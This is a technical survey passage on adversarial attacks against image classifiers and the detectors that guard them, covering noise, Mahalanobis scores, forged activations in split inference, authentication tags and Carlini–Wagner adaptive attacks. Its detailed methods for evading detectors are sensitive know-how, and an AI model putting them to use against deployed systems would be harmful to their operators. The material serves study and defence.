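Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, counted how often random noise changes a classifier's label. They trained networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart and found a small adversarial perturbation for about 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations, up to five times as long as the adversarial one, to each of these images. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for only 2.6% of the images. The share rose to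 40.6% when the random perturbations were up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, whose images have about 50 times as many dimensions, the share at up to ten times the length was 2.5% for one network and 1.4% for another.

They also proved a bound for a flat boundary at distance $r$ from the image. If the noise comes from a ball of radius $R$, the probability that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

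$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

For CIFAR-10, with $d = 3{,}072$ and $R = 10r$, this bound is about one in 10 million per draw, so 2,000 draws should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. The measured rate was 40.6%. Either the boundaries are not flat at that distance, or the attack overestimated how far away they are. If the true distance were half as large, the bound would rise to about 1% per draw. The theory gets the direction right but can badly underestimate how often large noise succeeds.

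Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that errors under random noise and adversarial examples are two forms of the same phenomenon. If a detector's decision boundary is flat and 1% of Gaussian noise draws cross it, the boundary is $2.33\sigma$ away, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation in each dimension. In 512 dimensions the noise has a length of about $22.6\sigma$, so an optimised perturbation can reach the boundary with about a tenth of that length. A detector that makes even a few mistakes under moderate noise is therefore easy to fool with an optimised perturbation.

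*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) tested a different kind of detector, which flags AI-generated images by how well a generative model can reconstruct them. It compared random noise with optimised perturbations, both limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8. Noise alone reduced some detectors to guessing, but on images from the FLUX generator, two of the detectors kept accuracies of about 85% and 75% under the strongest noise. Perturbations optimised for a different detector or generator easily defeated even the more robust detectors.

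### Why noise raises a Mahalanobis distance

For a linear score, noise is as likely to help an attacker as to hurt. This isn't so for the squared Mahalanobis distance. Let $z = a - \hat{\mu}$ be the difference between an input's activations and a class average. After adding noise, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z+\eta)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}(z+\eta)\right] = z^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}z + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\eta]^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}z + \mathbb{E}\left[\eta^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\eta\right]$$

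The middle term is zero because the noise averages zero. In the last term, $\mathbb{E}[\eta_i\eta_j]$ is $\sigma^2$ when $i = j$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of $\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}$ remain:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z+\eta)^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}(z+\eta)\right] = z^{\top}\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}z + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}\right)$$

The increase does not depend on $z$, so clean and adversarial inputs move up by the same amount on average. In the earlier example with two neurons, the trace of $\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}$ is 10/9. Noise with $\sigma = 1$ raises the frog's expected squared distance from 2 to 3.1 and the altered truck's from 18 to 19.1. (If the detector takes the nearest of several classes, the average increase can be slightly smaller, because noise sometimes moves an input closer to another class.)

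Noise rarely brings an input closer to the class average because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line between them. A perpendicular step always increases the distance.

### A worked example with 512 activations

Suppose a layer has 512 activations, and clean activations are Gaussian around the class average with identity covariance. The squared distance from a clean input's activations to that average then has mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2 \cdot 512} = 32$. If we treat this distance as normally distributed, a threshold of $512 + 1.645 \cdot 32 = 564.6$ gives a 5% false-positive rate.

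Suppose an attack produces activations with the same spread, but shifted from the class average by a vector of squared length 80. Their squared distance has mean $512 + 80 = 592$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2(512 + 2 \cdot 80)} = 36.7$. The threshold is 0.75 standard deviations below this mean, so the detector catches about 77% of these attacks.

Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ on every input multiplies the variance of each activation by 1.04. The mean score for clean inputs rises to 532.5, and the standard deviation rises to 33.3. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate is about 17%. The mean score for attacks also rises, to 612.5, and the detector catches about 90% of them.

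The noise makes attacks easier to catch, but the operator may not accept the extra false positives. A service that receives a million clean images a day would reject 170,000 of them instead of 50,000. If the operator raises the threshold to 587.2, the false-positive rate returns to 5%, but detection drops to about 75%, slightly below the rate without noise.

With $\sigma = 1$ and the old threshold, the detector would flag almost every input. A 5% false-positive rate requires a threshold of 1,129. The attacks' mean score is 1,104, so the detector catches only about 36% of them.

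The true distributions are chi-squared, with a slightly longer upper tail than a normal distribution. The threshold of 564.6 would flag 5.3% of clean inputs, and the correct threshold is 565.7. The table compares the two calculations.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Threshold | False positives, normal | False positives, chi-squared | Detection, normal | Detection, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | set for 5% | 5% | 5% | 77% | 76% |
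| 0.2 | unchanged | 17% | 16% | 90% | 89% |
| 0.2 | reset for 5% | 5% | 5% | 75% | 73% |
| 1 | unchanged | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 | reset for 5% | 5% | 5% | 36% | 34% |

In this example, random noise hides attacks mainly by forcing the defender to loosen the threshold. The gap between the clean mean and the attack mean is 80 at every noise level, but the spread of the clean scores grows from 32 to 64 as $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 1, so the gap halves relative to that spread. The AUC falls from about 0.95 to 0.94 at $\sigma = 0.2$ and to 0.80 at $\sigma = 1$.

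So an attacker gains nothing by adding noise only to their own inputs. Clean inputs would score as before, the operator would have no reason to change the threshold, and detection would rise from 77% to 90%. Noise can help the attacker only if it affects everyone's inputs. This happens when the transmission channel is noisy, where *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) reports more false alarms, or when the defender adds noise deliberately.

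The activations of a typical attack in the example are $\sqrt{592} \approx 24.3$ from the class average, and the original threshold corresponds to a distance of 23.8. An attacker who could optimise a perturbation to move the activations straight towards the average would need a length of 0.6 to get below the threshold. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ is about eight times as long and moves the activations away from the average. The $\sqrt{d}$ rule fails here because it assumes a nearly flat boundary, while this boundary is a sphere around the class average.

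### How much depends on the detector and the data

The smaller amount of noise would barely change a linear detector's scores. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 and $\lVert w\rVert = 1$, noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ raises the standard deviation to 1.02 and the false-positive rate from 5% to 5.3%. The squared distance changes much more because it adds up the noise from all 512 directions, while the linear score includes noise from only one.

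The example also understates the effect of noise, because it assumes an identity covariance and real activations vary unevenly. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) discusses this unevenness as a problem for experiments that perturb a language model's activations equally in all directions. In a Mahalanobis detector, $\hat{\Sigma}^{-1}$ gives the largest weights to the directions with the least variation, so noise in those directions raises the score most. Suppose 12 of the 512 directions have a variance of 0.01 instead of 1. The trace of the inverse rises from 512 to 1,700, and the same noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ now pushes the false-positive rate above 60%. A defender who knows about the noise can limit the increase by re-estimating the covariance from noisy activations, which reduces those weights.

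Trained detectors may not follow the derivation. A small network trained to separate clean from adversarial activations learns a rule that works on its training data, but that training doesn't determine its output for activations unlike any in the data. Noise easily produces such activations. For instance, ReLU outputs are never negative, but adding Gaussian noise to them makes about half of the zeros negative. The detector may flag all such inputs or accept all of them.

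An attack that a detector wasn't trained on can reverse its ranking, so that attacked inputs score as less suspicious than clean ones. This happened with the uncertainty detector that Ma and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues saw the same reversal on a 100-layer DenseNet with a detector that used kernel density and softmax confidence. Its AUC against BIM was 0.97 when they trained it on BIM, but 0.03 when they trained it on FGSM. If noise affects a trained detector similarly, it could hide attacks without any change to the threshold.

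The derivation also assumes that the noise enters at the layer the detector reads. Noise in the pixels first passes through the earlier layers, which can turn it into ordinary-looking activations. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) tested Mahalanobis detectors on images drawn from various noise distributions and counted a test as failed if the detector accepted more than 10% of the images as normal. Standard Mahalanobis detectors failed some of these tests. Rescaling every activation vector to the same length before computing the distance largely fixed the problem.

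### The wrong label must survive the noise

Noise that gets an attack past the detector doesn't help the attacker if it also restores the correct label. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, measured how likely pixel noise is to do this. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, added Gaussian noise to each image 100 times at varying strengths relative to the adversarial distortion, and recorded the labels.

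Some adversarial images lost their wrong label under weak noise, but removing all the wrong labels took noise considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion. The original images' labels were much more stable. On ImageNet, either nearly all of an image's 100 noisy copies kept the label or nearly all lost it, depending on the image.

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) also found that adversarial images are less stable than clean ones, and attributed this to the curvature of the loss. The largest curvature values were on average ten times higher around adversarial images than around clean ones, so a small random step can change the loss much more, which can also change the label. An attacker can probably reduce this instability by pushing the image further past the class boundary, but this may also make its activations more unusual.

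Noise added directly to hidden activations may be less likely to change the model's label than its size suggests. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that in GPT-2, an early language model, random changes to the activations affected the output less than changes along the difference between two real activation vectors. This helps an attacker who wants the model to keep giving the wrong answer after the noise is added.

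The bypass rate is the share of attacks that both pass the detector and fool the classifier. If every attack fooled the classifier before noise was added, the bypass rate was 23%. In the worked example with $\sigma = 1$ and a reset threshold, 64% of the attacks pass the detector after noise is added. If half of the attacks still fool the classifier, regardless of their detector score, the bypass rate rises to 32%. If only a third do, it falls to 21%, and the attacker would have done better without noise.

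## Attackers who alter the activations themselves

Random noise is a weak attack because it uses no information about the detector. An attacker with write access can use the detector's gradients to compute a change to the activations that lowers the suspicion score. Researchers have simulated this attack on ordinary image classifiers and have also studied attacks on split inference, where the activations travel over a computer network and an outsider could realistically change them.

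### Running PGD on the activations

Sterneck, Moitra and Panda (2021), in *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell clean activations from adversarial ones, much as Metzen and colleagues had done. Metzen's group had found the best layer to read by trying several. Sterneck and colleagues wanted a rule for choosing it, so they defined adversarial noise sensitivity:

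$$\mathrm{ANS}_l = \sqrt{\left(a^l_{\mathrm{adv}} - a^l\right)^2}$$

Here $a^l$ stands for the activations of layer $l$ on a clean image, and $a^l_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for those on its adversarial copy. A high value means the attack changes the layer's activations a lot. In VGG19, a standard image classifier, the measure peaked at layers 4 and 7 under both FGSM and PGD.

To test the measure, they switched off growing shares of the neurons in each layer. Accuracy generally fell faster for layers with high values, but it barely changed for layers 18 to 20, whose values were also high. The measure also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's activations and halving the weights applied to them leaves the output the same but doubles that layer's value.

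Sterneck and colleagues placed the detector, which had two fully connected layers, after layer 7 of VGG19 and after the first block of ResNet18, another standard classifier. Because the detector reads an early layer, the system can save energy by stopping work on a flagged image, but total energy use falls only when attacks are common. With 1% adversarial images, their figures for ResNet18 imply that the system uses about 4% more energy than the classifier alone.

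They used PGD at five settings. Three were weak, with a limit of 0.125 per value and 7, 20 or 100 steps of 0.007. Two were strong, with a limit of 8 and steps of 0.5. They don't give the scale of the pixel values, but the weakest attack cut ResNet18's accuracy to 0.21%. On a scale from 0 to 255, a change of 0.125 is less than one level of brightness and could hardly reduce accuracy that much. The pixel values must therefore span a few units at most, so a limit of 8 lets the attacker replace the whole image.

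Against oblivious attackers on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 detector trained on the weakest attack setting had an AUC of 1.000 at all five settings. Detectors trained on the strong settings scored only 0.500 to 0.632 against the weak ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the detector scored at least 0.999 against attacks computed on ResNet18, but between 0 and 0.36 against attacks computed on a different network.

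Sterneck and colleagues then simulated an attacker with write access to the activations. The attacker ran PGD on the image to fool the classifier, then ran PGD again on the resulting activations before the detector read them. ResNet18 detectors trained on weak attacks had AUCs of 0.000 to 0.005 when the changes were weak. Those trained on strong attacks had AUCs of 0.500.

When the AUC is 0, a defender who also rejected unusually low scores could in principle catch all of these attacks. But the attacker could then stop PGD once the score reached a typical clean value.

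These changes were optimised with PGD, which starts from a random point but follows a gradient at every later step. Sterneck and colleagues call adversarial perturbations "noise", but they did not test random noise on the activations, so the near-zero AUCs are not evidence that random noise defeats a detector.

Against the strong settings, the detectors trained on weak attacks scored 1.000 again. Sterneck and colleagues suggest that such large changes make the activations too different from clean ones to fool the detector. But an attacker who may change each activation by up to 8 may also change it by 0.125, and the small changes had already worked. The perfect score therefore shows that PGD searched badly with steps of 0.5, not that the detector can withstand an attacker with more freedom.

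### Whether the classifier stayed fooled

Sterneck and colleagues report only the detector's scores for this test, so they don't confirm that the classifier stayed fooled.

They also don't make clear whether the classifier's later layers received the altered activations. If only the detector received them, the altered image would still have fooled the classifier, but an attacker who can do this could instead give the detector the stored activations of any clean photograph. If the later layers also received the altered activations, the changes could have restored the correct label, since PGD was making the activations look clean to the detector.

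To pass the detector and keep the wrong label, an attacker would have to optimise for both. If $g$ is the part of the classifier after the detector's layer, $s$ is the suspicion score and $a$ is the list of activations, the attacker looks for a change $\eta$ that solves

$$\max_{\lVert\eta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L\left(g(a+\eta), y\right) - \lambda\, s(a+\eta)$$

The first term rewards a wrong label, the second rewards a low suspicion score, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

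Zhang, Abdi and Restuccia (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Latent Representations of Neural Networks*, did measure both outcomes, although their attacker optimised only for the wrong label. They took the activations that a modified 152-layer ResNet produced for five random ImageNet classes, and changed them either with PGD or with Gaussian noise. Their detector was the Local Outlier Factor, which compares how densely clean activations surround a point with how densely they surround its neighbours. They repeated the experiment 100 times and averaged the results:

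| Activations | Classifier accuracy | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.95% | 8.65% |
| Changed by PGD | 0.45% | 0.07% |
| With Gaussian noise | 20.78% | 100% |

PGD could change each activation by at most 0.01, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so the noise was typically at least 100 times as large. The comparison shows that a very small optimised change can ruin the classifier's accuracy and still pass a simple detector, while the much larger noise did less damage and the detector caught all of it. Because the sizes differed so much, we can't tell from this comparison how a detector treats noise and PGD of equal size. It isn't clear why the detector flagged the PGD activations less often than the clean ones.

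### Whether activations are harder to attack than images

Zhang and colleagues also argue that hidden activations are harder to attack than images. They ran ten attacks on the same network with equal numerical limits for pixels and activations, and each attack succeeded less often on the activations. On average, the success rate was 57% lower.

But an activation has no fixed range, so a limit of 0.01 doesn't mean the same for an activation as for a pixel. Nobody looks at activations, so an attacker with write access doesn't need to keep the changes too small to see. The network also contained a narrow layer that compressed the activations before transmission. When Zhang and colleagues compressed the data without such a layer, one attack succeeded almost equally often on images and activations.

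They support the result with a proof based on mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $X$ the image and $T_{\mathrm{adv}}$ the activations after an attacker has changed them directly. For an attack on the image, let $X_{\mathrm{adv}}$ be the altered image and $T'$ its activations. The proof assumes that both attacks cause the same distortion:

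$$I(X;Y) - I(T_{\mathrm{adv}};Y) = I(X_{\mathrm{adv}};Y) - I(T';Y)$$

Altering an image can't add information about its original label, so $I(X;Y) \ge I(X_{\mathrm{adv}};Y)$. It follows that directly altered activations keep at least as much information about the label as activations computed from an altered image, or $I(T_{\mathrm{adv}};Y) \ge I(T';Y)$.

The algebra is correct, but the right-hand side leaves out the information that the image attack destroyed in the image. Suppose the original image carries 3 bits about the label, the altered image carries 2, and the distortion is 1 bit on both sides. The activation attack then destroys 1 bit in total and leaves 2, while the image attack destroys 2 and leaves 1. The proof therefore compares a stronger image attack with a weaker activation attack.

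### Training on altered activations

Sterneck and colleagues tried to repair their detector by running PGD on the adversarial activations with probability 0.5 during training. After this retraining on weak attacks, the ResNet18 detectors had AUCs of 1.000 against strong attacks and at least 0.988 against weak ones, except in one weak-attack test where the AUC was 0.800. The lowest AUC for a VGG19 detector retrained on weak attacks was 0.973.

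The repair often failed against weak attacks when the detector was trained on strong ones. Both VGG19 detectors trained on strong attacks had an AUC of 0.000 against the two weakest settings. Of the two ResNet18 detectors trained on strong attacks, one scored 0.500 against all three weak settings, and the other scored 0.475 against the weakest but 1.000 against the other two.

A defender therefore has to guess the size of the changes in advance, and an attacker can choose a smaller size. The good results also come from tests against the same kind of PGD used to train the detector, with fixed step sizes and again without a check on the classifier. Training against a wider range of adaptive attacks is a much harder test.

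### Split inference gives outsiders a chance to write

Split inference makes write access realistic because the activations leave the machine that produced them. *Position Matters* (2026) describes split inference for a vision transformer, an image classifier built from a sequence of blocks. A device runs the blocks up to a chosen split point, and a server runs the rest and returns the logits. Operators use it because small devices can't run a large network fast enough and sending compressed activations can take less bandwidth than sending the input.

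The server can run a detector on the activations it receives, where someone tampering with the connection can't reach it. Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025) consider such an attacker in *AdVAR-DNN*. They assume that the device and the server are trustworthy and that the attacker intercepts the activations between them, for instance at a relay. They argue that these links are often unencrypted because small devices lack the energy and computing power for encryption. The attacker doesn't know the network, its parameters or the layer where the operator split it.

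The attack uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses its input into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code. In one example, the VAE compresses 100,352 activations from VGG19 into 32 numbers. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker records activations passing over the link and trains the VAE on them.
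2. When new activations arrive, the encoder turns them into a code $z_o$.
3. The attacker picks a target code $z_t$, which belongs to different activations, and mixes the two as $z_\nu = (1-\nu)z_o + \nu z_t$. The strength $\nu$ runs from 0 to 1.
4. The decoder turns $z_\nu$ into forged activations, which the attacker sends on to the server.

The attacker forges activations that imitate ones the attacker has seen before, without using random noise or computing a gradient through the classifier. Yousefi and colleagues trained the VAEs on 50,000 recordings, but found that the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers rose little after the first 2,000.

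At full strength, the forged activations reduced VGG19's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 82.2% to 0% when the operator split the network at layer 20, and the average confidence in the predicted labels was about 0.99. The attack worked less well at some other layers, such as layer 16, where accuracy was still 42% at full strength.

The attack often succeeds even at strength zero, where the attacker mixes in nothing from the target. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, a follow-up by Yousefi and Debroy, gives success rates at strength zero of 83% for AlexNet split at layer 3 and 77% for VGG19 split at layer 12. In the earlier paper, the VAE only copies the activations at strength zero, but the copies are so poor that AlexNet's accuracy falls from 78% to 13% and VGG19's from 82.2% to 19%. These relative drops match the success rates, so most of the attack's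 measured success in these cases comes from poor copying.

A detector can catch the VAE attack only because its forged activations are imperfect. An attacker on the link could avoid these errors by recording the real activations of one image and sending them in place of another's. No detector that examines each message on its own could find anything wrong, because a real image produced the activations.

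### Channel noise causes false alarms

Yousefi and Debroy studied how to detect the forgeries when the connection is noisy. They modelled the noise with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most disturbances are small but a few are very large. Noise they call severe lowered VGG19's accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points, and extreme noise lowered it by 8.29 points.

The detector coped less well. It used a second VAE, which the defender had trained on clean activations, to compute two scores for each message. One was the error in rebuilding the activations and the other was a shift in the latent code. A simple version flagged any message whose scores lay outside a certain radius:

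| Connection | Attacks detected | Clean messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 94.5% | 0.4% |
| With noise | 95.8% | 30.1% |

As with the Mahalanobis distance, the noise caused false alarms and did not hide the attacks.

The size of the increase may reflect the share of messages that were noisy. Noise affected 30% of the messages in the moderate and severe settings. If this test used one of those settings, the detector flagged nearly every noisy clean message and almost none of the others.

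A second detector in the same comparison is listed with perfect precision, which would mean no false alarms, and a false-positive rate of 88%. These figures contradict each other, so only the results for the radius detector are usable.

### A detector that allows for noise

To reduce the false alarms, Yousefi and Debroy used a difference between noise and forgery. A burst of noise changes a few activations by a large amount, while the attacker's VAE rebuilds all of them and tends to get many slightly wrong.

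Their detector first computes the residuals, which are the absolute differences between the activations it receives and its own VAE's reconstruction of them. It then computes the median of the residuals and their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the residuals from that median.

Suppose five clean activations have residuals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their median is 3, the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the MAD is 1. The reconstruction error, the sum of the squared residuals, is 55. The table shows what happens if noise turns the last residual into 500, and if a forgery doubles all five.

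| Residuals | Reconstruction error | Median | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 55 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise: 1, 2, 3, 4, 500 | 250,030 | 3 | 1 |
| Forgery: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 220 | 6 | 2 |

A detector that uses only the reconstruction error would score the noisy message as far more suspicious than the forgery. Using the median and the MAD identifies the forgery instead.

The detector combines the reconstruction error, the latent shift, the median residual and the MAD in a One-Class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it. It needs no examples of attacks, but it does need an initial period without them. Checking a message took between 6.5 and 47 milliseconds on the test server.

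The next table shows AUCs under severe noise at an attack strength of 0.8, with and without the two noise-aware features. It also shows the classifier's accuracy on the attacker's copies at strength zero, which Yousefi and colleagues measured in the earlier paper. With the original activations, accuracy was 82% for VGG19 and 78% for AlexNet.

| Network and layer | Accuracy on copies | AUC without noise features | AUC with noise features |
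|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, 12 | 19% | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| VGG19, 16 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| VGG19, 18 | 67% | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| VGG19, 20 | 78% | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| AlexNet, 3 | 13% | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| AlexNet, 6 | 44% | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, 8 | 36% | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| AlexNet, 10 | 41% | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The noise-aware features helped a lot at most layers, but the AUC was close to chance at the deepest layer of each network. The quality of the attacker's copies can't fully explain this. VGG19's copies were best at its deepest layer, but they were also good at layer 18, where the detector still caught nearly everything. Yousefi and Debroy attribute the low AUC to forgeries made at deeper layers resembling clean activations more closely.

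The AUC also makes the result for VGG19 at layer 20 look slightly worse than it was. At the threshold the detector used, the average of its detection rate and its acceptance rate for clean messages was 73%. Under extreme noise, this average fell to 54% and the AUC fell to 0.47. AlexNet's AUCs under extreme noise were between 0.53 and 0.71, while MobileNet's reached 0.94 at one layer.

Stronger attacks weren't always easier to detect. At layer 20 of VGG19 under severe noise, the AUC was 0.82 at attack strength 0.2 but 0.56 at 0.8. The detector may be reacting to traces of the attacker's VAE, which are present at every strength, as well as to the change of content.

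All these results are for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and can't query it. An adaptive attacker could train the forging VAE to keep the four features within their normal ranges, but Yousefi and Debroy didn't test this.

### Authenticating the activations

If the device and the server are both trustworthy, the server only has to check whether the activations it received are the ones the device sent, not whether they look normal. This is a standard problem in cryptography.

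With a message authentication code, the device and the server share a secret key. The device computes a short tag from the key and the activations and sends both the tag and the activations to the server. The server recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag for altered activations, however realistic they look. Including a counter or timestamp in the tagged message also prevents the attacker from resending old activations.

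A 32-byte tag adds less than 0.01% to the size of the activations at layer 20 of VGG19, where 100,352 activations take up about 400,000 bytes if each is a 32-bit number. Yousefi and Debroy justify statistical detection partly by the burden of protecting the data cryptographically on small devices, but the methods they name are fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, which let a server compute on data it can't read and require far more resources than a tag.

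Encryption of that kind also protects the privacy of activations rather than their integrity. In *A More Secure Split*, Khan, Nguyen and Michalas (2023) had a device encrypt its activations homomorphically while it trained a network together with a server. The server could compute on the activations without being able to read them, but accuracy fell by 2.65%. Because homomorphic encryption lets others compute on encrypted data, an attacker could use it to alter the data, so the parties also need authentication.

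A tag covers exact bits, so transmission errors also make it fail. Ordinary digital links correct errors or send the data again, but some systems are designed to work with incomplete data. In *Packet-Loss-Tolerant Split Inference for Delay-Sensitive Deep Learning in Lossy Wireless Networks* (2021), the device shuffles the activations and spreads them over many packets, and the server scales up whatever arrives to make up for the rest. Such a system could tag each packet separately and treat a packet with a bad tag as lost. An attacker could still block packets, but could no longer choose the values the server receives.

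Tags don't help if the attacker controls the sending device, because that device holds the key and will produce valid tags for altered activations. *Detection and Mitigation of Subtle Feature-map Attacks* (Patel, Hasan and Rahman, 2024) considers this kind of threat, in which one or more of the devices sharing the computation are malicious. A statistical detector may still catch crude changes.

The server could also check the device's work. *VeriSplit* (2024) covers the reverse case, in which a device checks computation it has handed to a machine it doesn't trust. The untrusted machine computes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to all its intermediate values. Later, the device asks for some of these values and checks that they match the fingerprint and were computed correctly. Checking a layer requires both its inputs and its outputs, so a server checking a device's first layers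 would need the image, which operators of split inference may not want to send. Even then, the check would only show that the activations came from that image.

Trusted hardware has a similar limit. Some processors contain a protected area that can run the first layers, keep the key secret from the rest of the device, and sign a statement of which program it ran. The signature is worthless if the attacker breaks into the protected area. An attacker who controls only the rest of the device can still give the protected area any image, and it will correctly compute and sign the activations for that image.

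## Attackers who alter only the input

An attacker who can't change the activations directly has to find an image within the allowed distance of the original that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. With read access, the attacker can compute gradients for both goals.

### One loss for two goals

Suppose the attacker wants the network to label a truck image $x$ as "frog", the target label $t$. Let $L(x', t)$ be the classifier's loss for that label, which falls as the network gives "frog" more probability. Let $s(x')$ be the suspicion score that the detector computes from the activations of the altered image $x'$. The usual attack adds the two into a joint loss:

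$$\min_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \; L(x', t) + \lambda\, s(x')$$

PGD then takes steps that lower this sum. The formula is almost the same as for an attacker with write access, but here PGD backpropagates gradients to the pixels, and every change to a pixel changes many activations at once.

If the weight $\lambda$ is too low, the search ends at an image that the network labels "frog" but the detector flags. If it is too high, the final image passes the detector but the network still labels it "truck", which gains the attacker nothing because the clean image already does the same.

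A good weight also depends on the scales of the two terms. A classifier's loss might be around 5, while a squared Mahalanobis distance over 512 activations is around 500, so a weight of 1 would let the detector's term dominate. Sometimes the choice of weight hardly matters. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes heavily distorted images that the classifier still labels correctly. For these images, a wide range of weights cut a Mahalanobis detector's detection rate from 100% to 0%.

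Researchers now often test detectors with such attacks. *USAD* (2026) subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss without any weight, and *GraphRectify* (2026) ends its evaluation with attacks on the classifier and detector together.

### Ten detectors in 2017

The joint loss became a standard test after Carlini and Wagner used versions of it on ten detectors from seven papers. They first tried an oblivious attack on each detector. If it failed, they tried an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the detector, then one with only partial knowledge.

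They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which sets no limit on the distance and solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the target class's logit is below the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target's logit is higher by $\kappa$. A higher $\kappa$ gives a "high-confidence" adversarial example. The attack searches for a suitable constant $c$. An effective detector should force the attacker to change the image much more, ideally enough for people to see the change.

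To include a detector, Carlini and Wagner built a combined classifier $G$ with one extra class for adversarial inputs:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N \\ \left(Z_D(x)+1\right)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

$Z_F$ gives the classifier's $N$ logits, and $Z_D$ is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. If the top class has a logit of 10 and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class gets 15 and $G$ outputs it. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra class gets 5 and $G$ outputs the classifier's label. Any attack that makes $G$ output "frog" therefore fools both networks.

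The table shows the outcomes, with distances given as mean $L_2$ distances. Principal component analysis (PCA) re-expresses data along directions ordered by how much the data vary along each one.

| Group | Detector | Oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Extra class for adversarial images | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Always works; distance up 10% on MNIST |
| Second classifier | Network that reads the pixels | 98% caught on MNIST | Always works; distance up 13% on MNIST |
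| Second classifier | Network that reads a hidden layer | 81% caught, 28% false positives | Works; distance up 34% |
| PCA | Late components of the image | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Works by leaving those components alone |
| PCA | Classifier restricted to early components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA | Components of hidden layers | Nearly all clean images rejected | Not needed |
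| Statistical test | Comparison of whole sets of images | Not caught | Not needed |
| Statistical test | Kernel density in the last hidden layer | Caught on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Works on MNIST; distance up 86% |
| Randomising or blurring | Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% success; distance about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
| Randomising or blurring | Blurred image | 80% of low-confidence examples lose the wrong label | Works with no extra distance |

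Three of these detectors read hidden layers. The first is the small network that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train, but their copy caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. When they used their own attack without adapting it to the detector, the copy caught 81% of the examples and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. The adaptive attack on $G$ then evaded the detector. It raised the mean distance only from 0.169 to 0.227, and the changes to the images were still invisible.

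The attack also worked on a detector that the attacker couldn't see. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of Metzen's detector on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them, with the classifier known. Of the low-confidence examples, 84% also evaded the other copy. High-confidence examples raised this to 98%, at a distance 28% larger. (The paper labels these figures MNIST, although it describes this detector as a defence only for CIFAR.)

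The second detector applies PCA to the activations of successive convolutional layers and rejects an image if the linear classifier at any layer flags it. Its designers reported that the first classifier caught 80% of images produced by an older attack, with no false positives. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the first classifier caught 56% at a false-positive rate of 40%, even though its training data included examples of that attack. The full series would have rejected 98% of clean images.

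The third is the kernel density of Feinman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time. So the altered truck usually lay closer to the training frogs than the original did to the training trucks, though the attacker hadn't tried to achieve this.

On MNIST, the density estimate did catch attacks made without knowledge of the detector. Carlini and Wagner then added a penalty for low density to their attack, which fell to zero once the altered digit's estimated density was higher than that of half the training images. The mean distance between the original and altered digits rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. An attacker without the defender's training data did equally well using a density estimate built from 5% as many images.

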